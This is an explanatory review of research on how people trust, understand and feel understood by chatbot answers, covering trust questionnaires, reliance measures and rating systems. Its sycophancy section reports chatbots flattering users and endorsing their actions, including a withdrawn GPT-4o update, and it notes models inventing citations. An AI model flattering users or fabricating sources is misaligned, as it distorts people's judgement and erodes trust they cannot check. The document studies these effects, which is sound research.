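# How people read chatbot answers: measuring trust, clarity and perceived empathy, and using the results in release decisions

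## What is being reviewed when people's reading of a chatbot is studied?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, which is software trained on a vast amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, examine how far users trust a chatbot's answers, whether they take away the right facts, and whether they feel cared for. Companies draw on some of this work when they decide to release, change or withdraw a system, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year.

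Suppose someone has recently started taking lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and asks a chatbot about a cough that keeps them awake. The chatbot replies, "That sounds exhausting. A dry cough is a common side effect of lisinopril, so the tablets may be the cause. Don't stop taking them on your own. Ask your doctor or pharmacist whether another drug would suit you better."

Maya takes the reply as a machine's guess and looks the drug up. Tom takes it as what a doctor would have told him and considers the matter settled. Ruth notices mainly the opening words and feels that somebody was sorry about her bad nights. Accuracy is a property of the text, so a pharmacist could check the reply against the drug's leaflet and approve it without knowing anything about its readers. A researcher who wants to know what Maya, Tom and Ruth made of it has to study them.

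Everyday speech lumps their reactions together as "trusting the chatbot". Researchers pull them apart, because each can change while the others stay put.

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people and automatic machinery, defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Trustworthiness* is how much trust the system deserves, which in their account depends on what it can actually do. If the company behind Tom's chatbot switches to a cheaper model that gets drug interactions wrong but still produces the same sentences about lisinopril, the chatbot becomes less trustworthy, but Tom trusts it as much as before because nothing he can see has changed.

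*Reliance* is what a person does with the answer. Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Tom may believe every word and still ring the pharmacist, because the pharmacy is open and his wife insists. Maya may doubt the reply but follow it anyway because it is two in the morning and she has nobody else to ask. Time, effort, workload and confidence in one's own judgement all affect whether trust leads to reliance, and later experiments have measured how much the two can differ.

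*Clarity* is how well readers understand what an answer says, including its limits and how certain it is. If the answer says the tablets "may" be to blame and Tom comes away sure that they are, he has missed the uncertainty. A reader who remembers only "common side effect" and stops the tablets has missed the most important part. Both could make these mistakes while trusting the chatbot just as much as Maya did.

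*Perceived authority* is the impression that an answer comes from a competent source and needs no checking. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists citations, a structured layout, assertive phrasing and a confident tone as features of chatbot text that contribute to it. If the lisinopril reply had neat headings and a reference to a prescribing guideline, Maya might not look the drug up, even though the advice would be the same.

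*Perceived empathy* is the impression of being understood, felt with or cared for, whether or not the system has any empathy. If "That sounds exhausting" were deleted, Ruth would probably lose that impression, though the medical content would be unchanged. *Anthropomorphism* is the attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to a system, and it can occur separately from perceived empathy. Ruth can feel comforted while knowing that the chatbot didn't worry about her. A suspicious reader who decides that the chatbot wants to sell him a newer drug is anthropomorphising without sensing any empathy.

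### ELIZA and the people who typed to it

Since the first chatbots, feeling understood by one has been different from believing it has a mind. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's own words. It scanned each sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence using a template attached to that keyword, and joined the pieces to a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it matched "you", then any words, then "me", and could reply "What makes you think I hate you" without using the meaning of "hate". If it found no keyword, it could fall back on remarks such as "Please go on".

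ELIZA's best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this role because patients excuse a therapist's apparent ignorance. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist asks to be told about boats, the patient will assume the question has some purpose. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption, and that it helps maintain the patient's "sense of being heard and understood". That sense is close to the modern notion of perceived empathy, and Weizenbaum was already locating it in the reader.

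Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) added the story that made the program famous. His secretary had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences while he looked on, and then asked him to leave the room. Later writers used the term *ELIZA effect* for the tendency to read far more understanding into a program's output than the program has.

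All this is weak evidence. Weizenbaum didn't report how many users took ELIZA for a person. New users of DOCTOR were also told to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and never step out of the role. When they did step out, the replies quickly got worse. The secretary may have made her request because she felt a sense of intimacy with the program, but it is just as plausible that she didn't want her employer reading over her shoulder.

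Weizenbaum knew that anecdotes would not settle the matter, so in his 1966 paper he sketched experiments that might. One was to make the program worse in controlled steps and see when people stopped believing they were talking to a human. Another was to tell people from the start that they were talking to a machine, then ask what the conversation had led them to believe about it. People were already basing important decisions on computer output, and Weizenbaum thought its credibility "demands investigation". If so simple a program could keep up an illusion of understanding, people might also credit it with judgement, and he saw "a certain danger" in that.

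### Politeness to a desktop computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford studied how people treat computers they know to be machines. They proposed that "computers are social actors" (CASA), meaning that people automatically apply the rules of human interaction to computers without believing that a computer is anything like a person. They distinguished this from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief.

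Their central experiment, from 1994, was based on the social rule that people judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. Students took a computer lesson of 20 facts about American culture and then a 12-question test, after which the computer praised its own teaching. Some then rated the lesson on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room. With ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the computer that had taught the lesson and 4.5 on the other.

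Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure from the original scripts with 132 people, and both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar attributes this to lost novelty, since a computer that behaved at all socially was strange in the early 1990s and is now familiar. But people today may assume that networked computers share their data, in which case they could have been polite in both rooms, as Heyselaar concedes. The original result, from twenty students, may also have been a fluke. Whichever explanation is right, the claim that everyone always responds this way, regardless of experience, has lost its best-known support.

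It is less clear whether the effect holds for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 study, assumes that it does, because chatbots are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. This is only an expectation, and if Heyselaar is right about novelty, the effect will fade as chatbots become familiar.

*High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (Huo, Li and Lin, 2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers showed 536 people in China a video in which an avatar gave advice about sleep. Everyone got the same advice in the same order, with the same medical disclaimer and "AI-generated" label, but half saw a more realistic, gesturing avatar with a more personal manner. Those viewers felt more strongly that someone was present, but the direct effect on their trust in the advice was not significant.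 A statistical model did find an indirect effect, in which felt presence raised the avatar's credibility, which in turn raised trust in the information. However, viewers answered all those questions at one sitting, so the researchers had to assume the order of these steps. The videos also differed in length and in several human-like features, so it is unclear which difference produced the sense of presence. Still, the experiment shows that a designer can make a system feel more present without clearly and directly increasing trust in what it says.

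### Trust that fits the machine

Research on trust in machines developed in aviation, shipping and manufacturing, where misplaced trust can cause serious damage. Lee and See open with pilots who left the autopilot in charge while it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, and with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers and lost the benefit. Engineers called the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. For chatbots, the usual terms are *overreliance*, accepting wrong advice, and *underreliance*, rejecting right advice. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice because one can tell the difference.

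More trust is therefore not an improvement in itself. Lee and See assess how well trust fits the system's real ability using three properties. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the level of capability. (The word also describes the match between stated or felt confidence and how often answers are correct.) Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function and moment or spread over the whole system. Specificity is very hard to achieve with a chatbot, which may be sound on a common side effect and poor on the dose for a small child, yet give both answers in the same window and the same tone. The underlying model may also change the next month.

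A trusting temperament is not the problem either. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

They name three kinds of information on which people can base trust: the system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which it was built. To judge performance, Tom would need the medical knowledge he came to ask for. He also can't see how the language model works and can only guess at what its makers wanted, so he has only the wording of the answer on which to base his trust.

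Giving people more information does not automatically match their trust to what chatbots do reliably. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the line "AI can make mistakes" or a series of cards explaining specific risks. Average trust in chatbots for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the plain disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot hardly differed, at 3.97 and 3.85. However, the cards' effect varied by task. They weakened people's preference for chatbots over web search for medical questions and for coping with an impairment, but made no measurable difference for emotional companionship. All of these results are self-reported, and the study did not observe what people did afterwards.

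Another reason for overreliance, *automation bias*, has little to do with wording. It is the tendency to favour a suggestion because a machine produced it, over one's own checking or contrary evidence. Tom might accept the lisinopril reply for this reason even if it were curt and badly written. Ibrahim and colleagues count automation bias among several mental shortcuts behind overreliance. They describe a case in which skilled people failed to check, when lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. The case alone cannot show which shortcut was at work, because haste would have produced the same brief.

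### The evidence, and the lack of a standard

Researchers collect five main kinds of evidence. Ratings record what people are able and willing to report of their impressions, such as how much they trust a reply or how warm they find it. Behavioural experiments record what people do with advice, such as whether they change their own answer after seeing the chatbot's. Comprehension tests show whether readers can correctly state what an answer said, including hedges such as "may". Records of real conversations show what people ask for and how they respond when no researcher has set the task, but seldom what they thought or did afterwards. Trials that follow people over weeks of use can detect habits and attachments that a single session cannot.

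"Human-computer interaction review" is a loose name for this family of practices. It has no standard procedure, and researchers do not agree on how to measure its central terms. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, notes that much research still measures trust with one general self-report, and that methods for measuring calibration vary so much that results are often hard to compare. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) finds that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different things but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions. Zhou and colleagues' trust score averages beliefs about a chatbot's honesty with willingness to give it a home address and to act on its advice. Lee and See would class that willingness as intention, a step beyond trust,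 so two studies that report the same drop in trust may have measured different things.

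## What do ratings and trust questionnaires measure?

Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers usually estimate it with a questionnaire, or *scale*. Respondents rate how much they agree with several statements (called *items*), such as "I am confident in the system", and the researchers add up or average the ratings. What the score means depends on the items and how the researchers chose them.

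### How researchers build a trust scale

To develop a questionnaire, researchers write more items than they need and give them to a few hundred people. They then use *factor analysis*, a statistical method, to find groups of items that people answer similarly. They assume that one unobserved attitude, called a factor, lies behind each group. In the simplest form, a person's answer to an item equals the item's *loading* times the person's level on the factor, plus an error specific to that item. Answers follow the factor closely when the loading is near 1 and hardly at all when it is near 0. Researchers drop items that load weakly or on two factors at once. This search for a grouping is called exploratory factor analysis. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers test a grouping they have already chosen, preferably with a new group of people.

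*Reliability* here means how consistently people answer items that should measure the same thing. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha. For k items with a similar spread of answers and average correlation r, alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Three items with an average correlation of 0.7 give an alpha of about 0.88. Twelve items need an average correlation of only 0.37 to give the same alpha, so a long scale can have a high alpha even if its items are loosely related. Alpha is also high when a scale contains one question three times in different words.

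*Convergent validity* is how closely a scale's scores rise and fall with measures of related things. A new trust scale should correlate with established trust scales and much less with unrelated traits. A more direct test is to show people a good system and a bad one and see whether the scores differ.

### The Trust-In-LLMs Index

De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, built a trust scale specifically for large language models (LLMs), the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI). They started from research on trust between co-workers, which separates affective trust, based on emotional bonds, from cognitive trust, based on judgements of competence and reliability. They wrote four items for each kind, each rated from 1 to 5.

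Before recruiting anyone, De Duro and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 fill in the questionnaire. They sent 160 requests, each describing an invented American with a particular age, sex, education, income and level of trust in LLMs, and got five sets of answers to each, or 800 sets. The items grouped consistently, although one way of counting factors gave two and another gave three. This is an inexpensive way to find badly worded items, but it is poor evidence about people. In the sample prompt they print, GPT-4 has to play a woman who does not trust LLMs at all. It will probably mark most trust items low in that role and high when playing a trusting person, so the items will correlate even if they are bad.

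The human sample was 1,000 US respondents, surveyed between May and August 2024. The factor analyses cover only 521 of them, because the other 479 had never used an LLM. De Duro and colleagues used 260 of the 521 to find how the items grouped and 261 to confirm the grouping. They kept six items and dropped two that loaded on both factors, one about feeling at ease sharing ideas with LLMs and one about LLMs working competently without making things up.

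The affective dimension, which they named "closeness with LLMs", has three:

- feeling dismay if conversations with an LLM suddenly stopped
- expecting a constructive and caring response to worries about one's wellbeing
- spending a lot of time improving one's prompts

The cognitive dimension, "reliance on LLMs", has the other three:

- counting on LLMs not to make one's job harder through careless work
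- keeping the last word for oneself despite trusting LLMs' results overall
- trusting LLMs more than other people

"Reliance" is an unfortunate name, since these items record attitudes and elsewhere in the field the word means behaviour.

TILLMI does well on the standard statistics. Alpha was 0.89 for closeness and 0.78 for reliance, and the two-factor model fitted the second group's answers closely. But the two factors correlated at 0.94 in that group, so they are hard to tell apart. De Duro and colleagues had earlier taken a correlation below 0.85 as a reason to keep both. Some of their exploratory statistics had also favoured a single factor, and they chose two partly because the theory of trust between co-workers has two. If a developer announced that an update had increased closeness but not reliance, readers would have good reason to doubt that the scale can separate them.

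The evidence that TILLMI measures trust is weaker. Scores correlated weakly with openness to experience (0.10 for closeness, 0.14 for reliance) and with extraversion (0.16 for both), but De Duro and colleagues did not give respondents an established trust scale for comparison. The average score, on a range from 6 to 30, was 14.55 for people who had used LLMs and 7.42 for people who had not. Part of that gap comes from the items, because someone who has never used an LLM can't have spent time improving prompts.

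The item "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" is plainly faulty because it contains two claims, yet agreement counts towards trust. De Duro and colleagues suspect that human respondents reacted only to the opening words, while GPT-4 responded to the whole sentence. Maya, who looks up whatever a chatbot tells her, could strongly agree because of the second half, which would raise her reliance score.

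### The older scales and their faults

Many researchers write their own questions about trust in AI. Those who use an established questionnaire most often choose one that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general, two decades before today's chatbots. People rate its 12 items from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five items concern distrust, such as whether the system is deceptive or likely to cause harm, and seven concern trust, such as whether it is dependable or has integrity.

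Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires used in human-robot interaction research, judge that the Jian scale follows 6 of 13 good practices. The scale's developers did not define trust or report any test of reliability or validity. They tested single words, then turned them into statements without explaining how, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

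A newer scale by Moritz Körber meets 8 of the same 13 standards, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). Körber does define trust, as a willingness to be vulnerable to what an automated system does. His 19 items cover more than Jian's, including the developers' intentions, whether the user understood why things happened, and whether the user already knew similar systems. Adding all the items together would therefore give a chatbot a higher trust score when the user already knew similar systems. Körber also added two items after his analysis, so his statistics do not cover them.

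The three scales would give different results for the same chatbot. A more soothing manner might raise TILLMI's closeness score, which partly reflects an expectation of care, without changing responses to Jian's items on reliability and deception. Sato, Braitman and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared Jian's scale with another automation scale and concluded that even these two measure different things.

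Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that Jian's scale is also biased towards positive answers. They counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. Because of this bias, a mean slightly above the midpoint is not evidence that people trust a system more than they distrust it. Comparisons between two systems are safer if the bias raises both scores by about the same amount.

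Researchers also disagree about how to score the scale. Jian and colleagues had found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, and so treated them as two ends of one line. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one of which behaved well and the other badly. The correlation was only −0.70, and a two-factor model fitted the answers better than a one-factor model, though still not well on every measure. They advise reporting trust and distrust separately. A middling combined score might come from a newcomer with no opinion, or from an experienced user who trusts a chatbot's poems but distrusts its references.

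*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 validation of the same scale, also found two factors but accepted a single score because responses were consistent across all the items. Both teams acknowledge that the second factor may only reflect the negative wording of the distrust items. Reporting two scores still seems better, since readers can combine them later but cannot recover them from a single score.

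Scharowski and colleagues' chatbot videos show that the scale can detect a difference in quality. Viewers gave a mean trust score of 4.57 to the chatbot that answered simple questions correctly, and 2.00 to the one that gave answers such as that the sky is brown. But every viewer knew the right answers. Someone asking about a drug interaction usually doesn't, so a poor chatbot's mistakes won't be as obvious to them.

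### Thumbs-up buttons and side-by-side choices

Chatbot companies collect far more ratings through their own products than researchers collect with scales. A thumbs-up button is in effect a questionnaire with one item, two possible answers and no definition of what the user is rating. Tom might click it because the reply about lisinopril and coughing was useful, and Ruth because it was sympathetic, but the company would receive two identical clicks. Both would probably click within seconds, before they could know whether a different tablet would stop the cough. Users who never click give no rating, and they may differ from users who do.

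In a side-by-side comparison, a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Developers often convert these choices into scores with a model in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. Equal scores mean an even split, and if A scores one point higher, about 73% of people should choose it. Comparisons avoid the problem that two people who think equally well of an answer may rate it 3 and 5. However, the scores are only relative, so one of two dangerous answers will still rank higher. The scores also depend on what the judges notice. A judge who does not know that stopping blood-pressure tablets can be risky may prefer a friendlier answer that recommends stopping them.

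Developers also train models to produce answers that people rate highly, so any flaw in the ratings can carry over to the chatbot. OpenAI, for example, used thumbs-up data to train the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

### Flattery and higher ratings

The best evidence of such a flaw comes from research on *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses beforehand.

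In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a personal dispute from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is in the wrong. They took the role of the person the forum had voted against, then read a reply that either endorsed this person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them.

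People who got the flattering version rated the answers 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats, and in the imagined disputes where the researchers varied only flattery and tone, they also rated their trust in the system's ability 6 to 8% higher and their trust in its integrity 6 to 9% higher, and were 13% more willing to use it again. They often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In the live chats, they rated themselves 25% more in the right about their dispute than the other group did, and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Both of these differences were larger in the imagined disputes.

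In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues also told some readers that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Readers trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but the label made no significant difference to how much flattery swayed their view of the dispute. So if a company's trust scores fall after it adds an "AI-generated" label, its users may not have become more careful.

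The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect annoyance at disapproval rather than pleasure in flattery. Nobody judged who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, so the flattering advice may have been correct for any one person. But the experiments assigned people to chatbots at random, so the two groups should have been at fault about equally often, and the difference in how they saw themselves afterward came from the chatbot.

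Cheng and colleagues argue that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This fits their argument but could have other causes, and they did not train a model to test it.

### What a trust score is good for

Questionnaires are useful because people's attitudes affect whether they take up a technology, and a company or health service may need to know that people distrust a system that works well. In the first two studies of *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 540 people read descriptions of AI systems such as a self-driving car and an assistant for choosing a phone plan. Statistical models that included their scores on Jian's scale explained more than 70% of the variation in how willing they were to use the system or follow its recommendations.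 The researchers also cut the scale to three items (whether people are confident in the assistant, find it reliable and can trust it), which predicted intentions about as well. A developer could easily ask users three questions after every update.

Still, those respondents had only read about the system, and they stated their intention right after rating their trust in it. The short scale's alpha of 0.97 implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between its items, so the three items are nearly redundant. Trust scores also overlap with satisfaction. Choudhury and Shamszare (2024), in *The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust in ChatGPT*, surveyed 607 regular American users in early 2023 and found that satisfied people reported more trust. Because they surveyed people only once, they could not tell which led to which.

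People may also give a high overall score even when they know about a serious weakness. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. They trusted ChatGPT least for entertainment and for producing citations, which it was known to invent. Yet confidence in its referencing correlated most strongly with students' overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch interpret this as automation bias, but the correlation could equally come from a few students who trusted ChatGPT with everything, including references.

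A trust questionnaire gives information only about the user, so it can't show whether the system deserves that trust. Suppose a hospital tries out two chatbots that answer questions about medicines. A hundred patients use each one and complete the three-item scale, and both chatbots get a mean of 5.2 out of 7. A pharmacist then checks 200 answers from each and finds 190 correct from chatbot A and 140 from chatbot B. The scores match because both chatbots write in the same clear, assured style and few patients know enough to catch a mistake. If patients followed all of these answers, they would act on 10 wrong ones from A and 60 from B.

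Suppose B's developer makes it more agreeable and its mean score rises by 0.4, roughly what flattery added to trust in ability in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. B would then score 5.6 to A's 5.2 but be wrong just as often as before. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. The hospital would have to record which answers patients accept to find out whether they can tell B's 60 wrong answers from its 140 right ones.

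## How can a study tell whether people rely on a chatbot when they should?

To study whether people rely on an AI when they should, most researchers use a two-step design. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Researchers need the first answer because someone whose final answer matches the advice may have known it already. They also know the correct answer, so they can mark the first answer, the advice and the final answer separately.

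The design comes from psychological research on how people take advice from each other, where it is called the judge-advisor system. The judge is the person who decides. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial with AI as the advisor. Participants read a profile of someone, made a prediction with two possible answers, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction and a written explanation, and had to identify the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again.

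### How far people follow advice

The simplest measure is the *agreement fraction*, the share of final answers that match the AI's advice. It includes answers that people would have given without the advice. The *switch fraction* is how often people change to the AI's answer when their first answer differed from it.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the whole distance:

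weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If someone guesses that a drive will take 100 minutes, a chatbot says 160, and the person settles on 145, the weight is 45/60, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it in full. The formula has no value when the first guess equals the advice, and it behaves badly when the two are close. Someone who moves from 100 to 110 after advice of 102 scores 5. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, which would give the driver 1.33 and give the highest scores to people who hardly moved.)

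In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made forecasts with advice from a company's AI or from a personal one. On a closely related measure, the company's AI had a weight of 0.65 and the personal AI had a weight of 0.55, though the margins of error overlapped widely. These weights can't be judged good or bad without knowing which AI forecast better. Agreement and switch fractions have the same limitation. For example, a switch fraction of 0.9 could be excellent or alarming, depending on how often the advice is right.

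### Eight possible cases

Since the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible cases. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found three ways of classifying these cases. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

To see how the views differ, suppose the hospital tests chatbot B on 200 questions about whether two medicines are safe to take together. Each has a yes-or-no answer, and the chatbot gets 140 right and 60 wrong, as before. The last column of the table gives invented results.

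| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 10 |
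| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 100 |

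The traditional view leaves out the answer people gave before seeing the advice. It counts anyone who ends up wrong after wrong advice as having over-relied, even if they would have been wrong without the advice.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) developed the appropriateness view to separate people whom the AI had misled from people who were mistaken all along. It counts only the four cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. If the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the AI confirms the person's first answer and the person then changes it, something other than reliance explains the change.

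Federico Cabitza and colleagues developed the dominance view, which is about how technology influences people, for good or ill. Its labels can confuse a newcomer. For example, a patient who starts out wrong and accepts correct advice shows "beneficial overreliance", though most other researchers would call this a success.

The over-reliance rate depends heavily on which view a study takes. On the traditional view, the hospital's patients over-relied on 52 of the chatbot's 60 wrong answers, or 87%. On the appropriateness view, they over-relied in 12 of the 20 cases where they had started out right, or 60%. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 12 by the number of initial disagreements, also 60, and gives 20%. A report that users "over-rely 20% of the time" therefore means little without the formula.

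Schemmer and colleagues' definition is the best of these for finding out what the chatbot changed, but it misses some harm because it counts people as misled only if they began with the right answer. A patient who wrongly thinks two medicines are safe together, and hears the same from a chatbot, may no longer ring the pharmacist. And when a question has three or more possible answers, someone can follow the AI's advice and swap one wrong answer for another.

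### Why one number is not enough

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the four cases with two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of people's own mistakes that they correct after right advice. The patients received right advice after 40 wrong first answers and corrected 30 of them, so their ratio is 0.75. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice. The patients received wrong advice after 20 right first answers and kept 8 of them, so their ratio is 0.40. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad can score high on both, because somebody who followed all advice would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and somebody who ignored it all would score the reverse.

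Overall accuracy would hide the second ratio. The patients gave 120 right answers on their own and 138 after seeing the advice, so their accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. A hospital that looked only at this rise would probably be pleased with the chatbot and miss that, when the chatbot was wrong, patients gave up more than half of the right answers they had started with. Some of those 12 patients might take a dangerous combination they would otherwise have avoided.

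The patients also did slightly worse than the chatbot, which got 140 right. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. To beat the AI, people must correct its wrong answers more often than they reject its right ones. These patients corrected 8 wrong answers and rejected 10 right ones. This standard is severe because people could judge advice quite well and still fail to improve on a chatbot that is right 99% of the time.

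Schemmer and colleagues tried out the two ratios in an experiment in which 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. For half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. Without highlighting, people corrected 30% of their mistakes after right advice and kept 72% of their right answers after wrong advice. With highlighting, they corrected 39% and kept 69%. The increase in corrected mistakes was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the decrease in right answers kept was not significant.

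Highlighting did not change how much people said they trusted the AI. People who trusted it more relied on it more, both when that meant correcting a mistake and when it meant giving up a right answer. One would expect this of people who can't tell good advice from bad.

Participants had little chance to, because the task was so hard that they got only about 55% right on their own, when guessing would have given 50%. The researchers had also picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it was normally right on 86%. This gave them enough mistakes to study, but it made following the AI look like a worse choice than it usually would be. Anyone who tests a very accurate chatbot will face the same choice, because a system that is wrong once in 100 answers would make only about two mistakes in a 200-question study.

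In other experiments, the two kinds of reliance have moved in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people who saw explanations with examples corrected more of their mistakes than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI. Those who saw examples also gave up more of their right answers than people who saw no explanation, though the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 25%.

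A single score can also rise when people's judgement hasn't improved. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. The paper warns against taking the higher score as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

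### Explanations and thinking first

Explanations from an AI have mostly not helped people catch its mistakes as much as many designers hoped. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude that people are often unable to follow only the advice that is right, and that extra support such as explanations has rarely brought the expected benefit. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on examples or influential features as having no overall effect on appropriate reliance, though they note that explanations have often increased overreliance. A chatbot can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so a justification unsurprisingly makes both more convincing.

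Links to sources may be more useful than explanations. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased people's reliance on a chatbot, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. Designers may ask people to decide before seeing the advice, or show it only on request. Raees and Papangelis class such "cognitive forcing" as helpful. But *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that while deciding first reduces reliance on wrong advice, experts who work this way are also less likely to use advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are. *Is That Clear?* reports that people tend to give lower ratings to designs that make them deliberate, so a company that chose its designs by user ratings might drop the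 safer one.

Across the interventions they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect. These results may not carry over to ordinary use. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, mostly through online platforms that pay people for small tasks, and many gave them tasks unrelated to their knowledge or interests. Someone paid a few pence to classify a photograph of a bird has less reason to check the AI's answer than someone deciding whether to stop a heart medicine. Seven studies used a simulated AI with staged advice, which let the researchers control its mistakes, but invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

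### Does asking for a first answer change the result?

People who consult a chatbot don't normally write down their own answer first. Asking them to do so could make them think harder, or make them reluctant to change their answer. Schemmer and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, and suspect it helps explain why their participants followed so little of the good advice.

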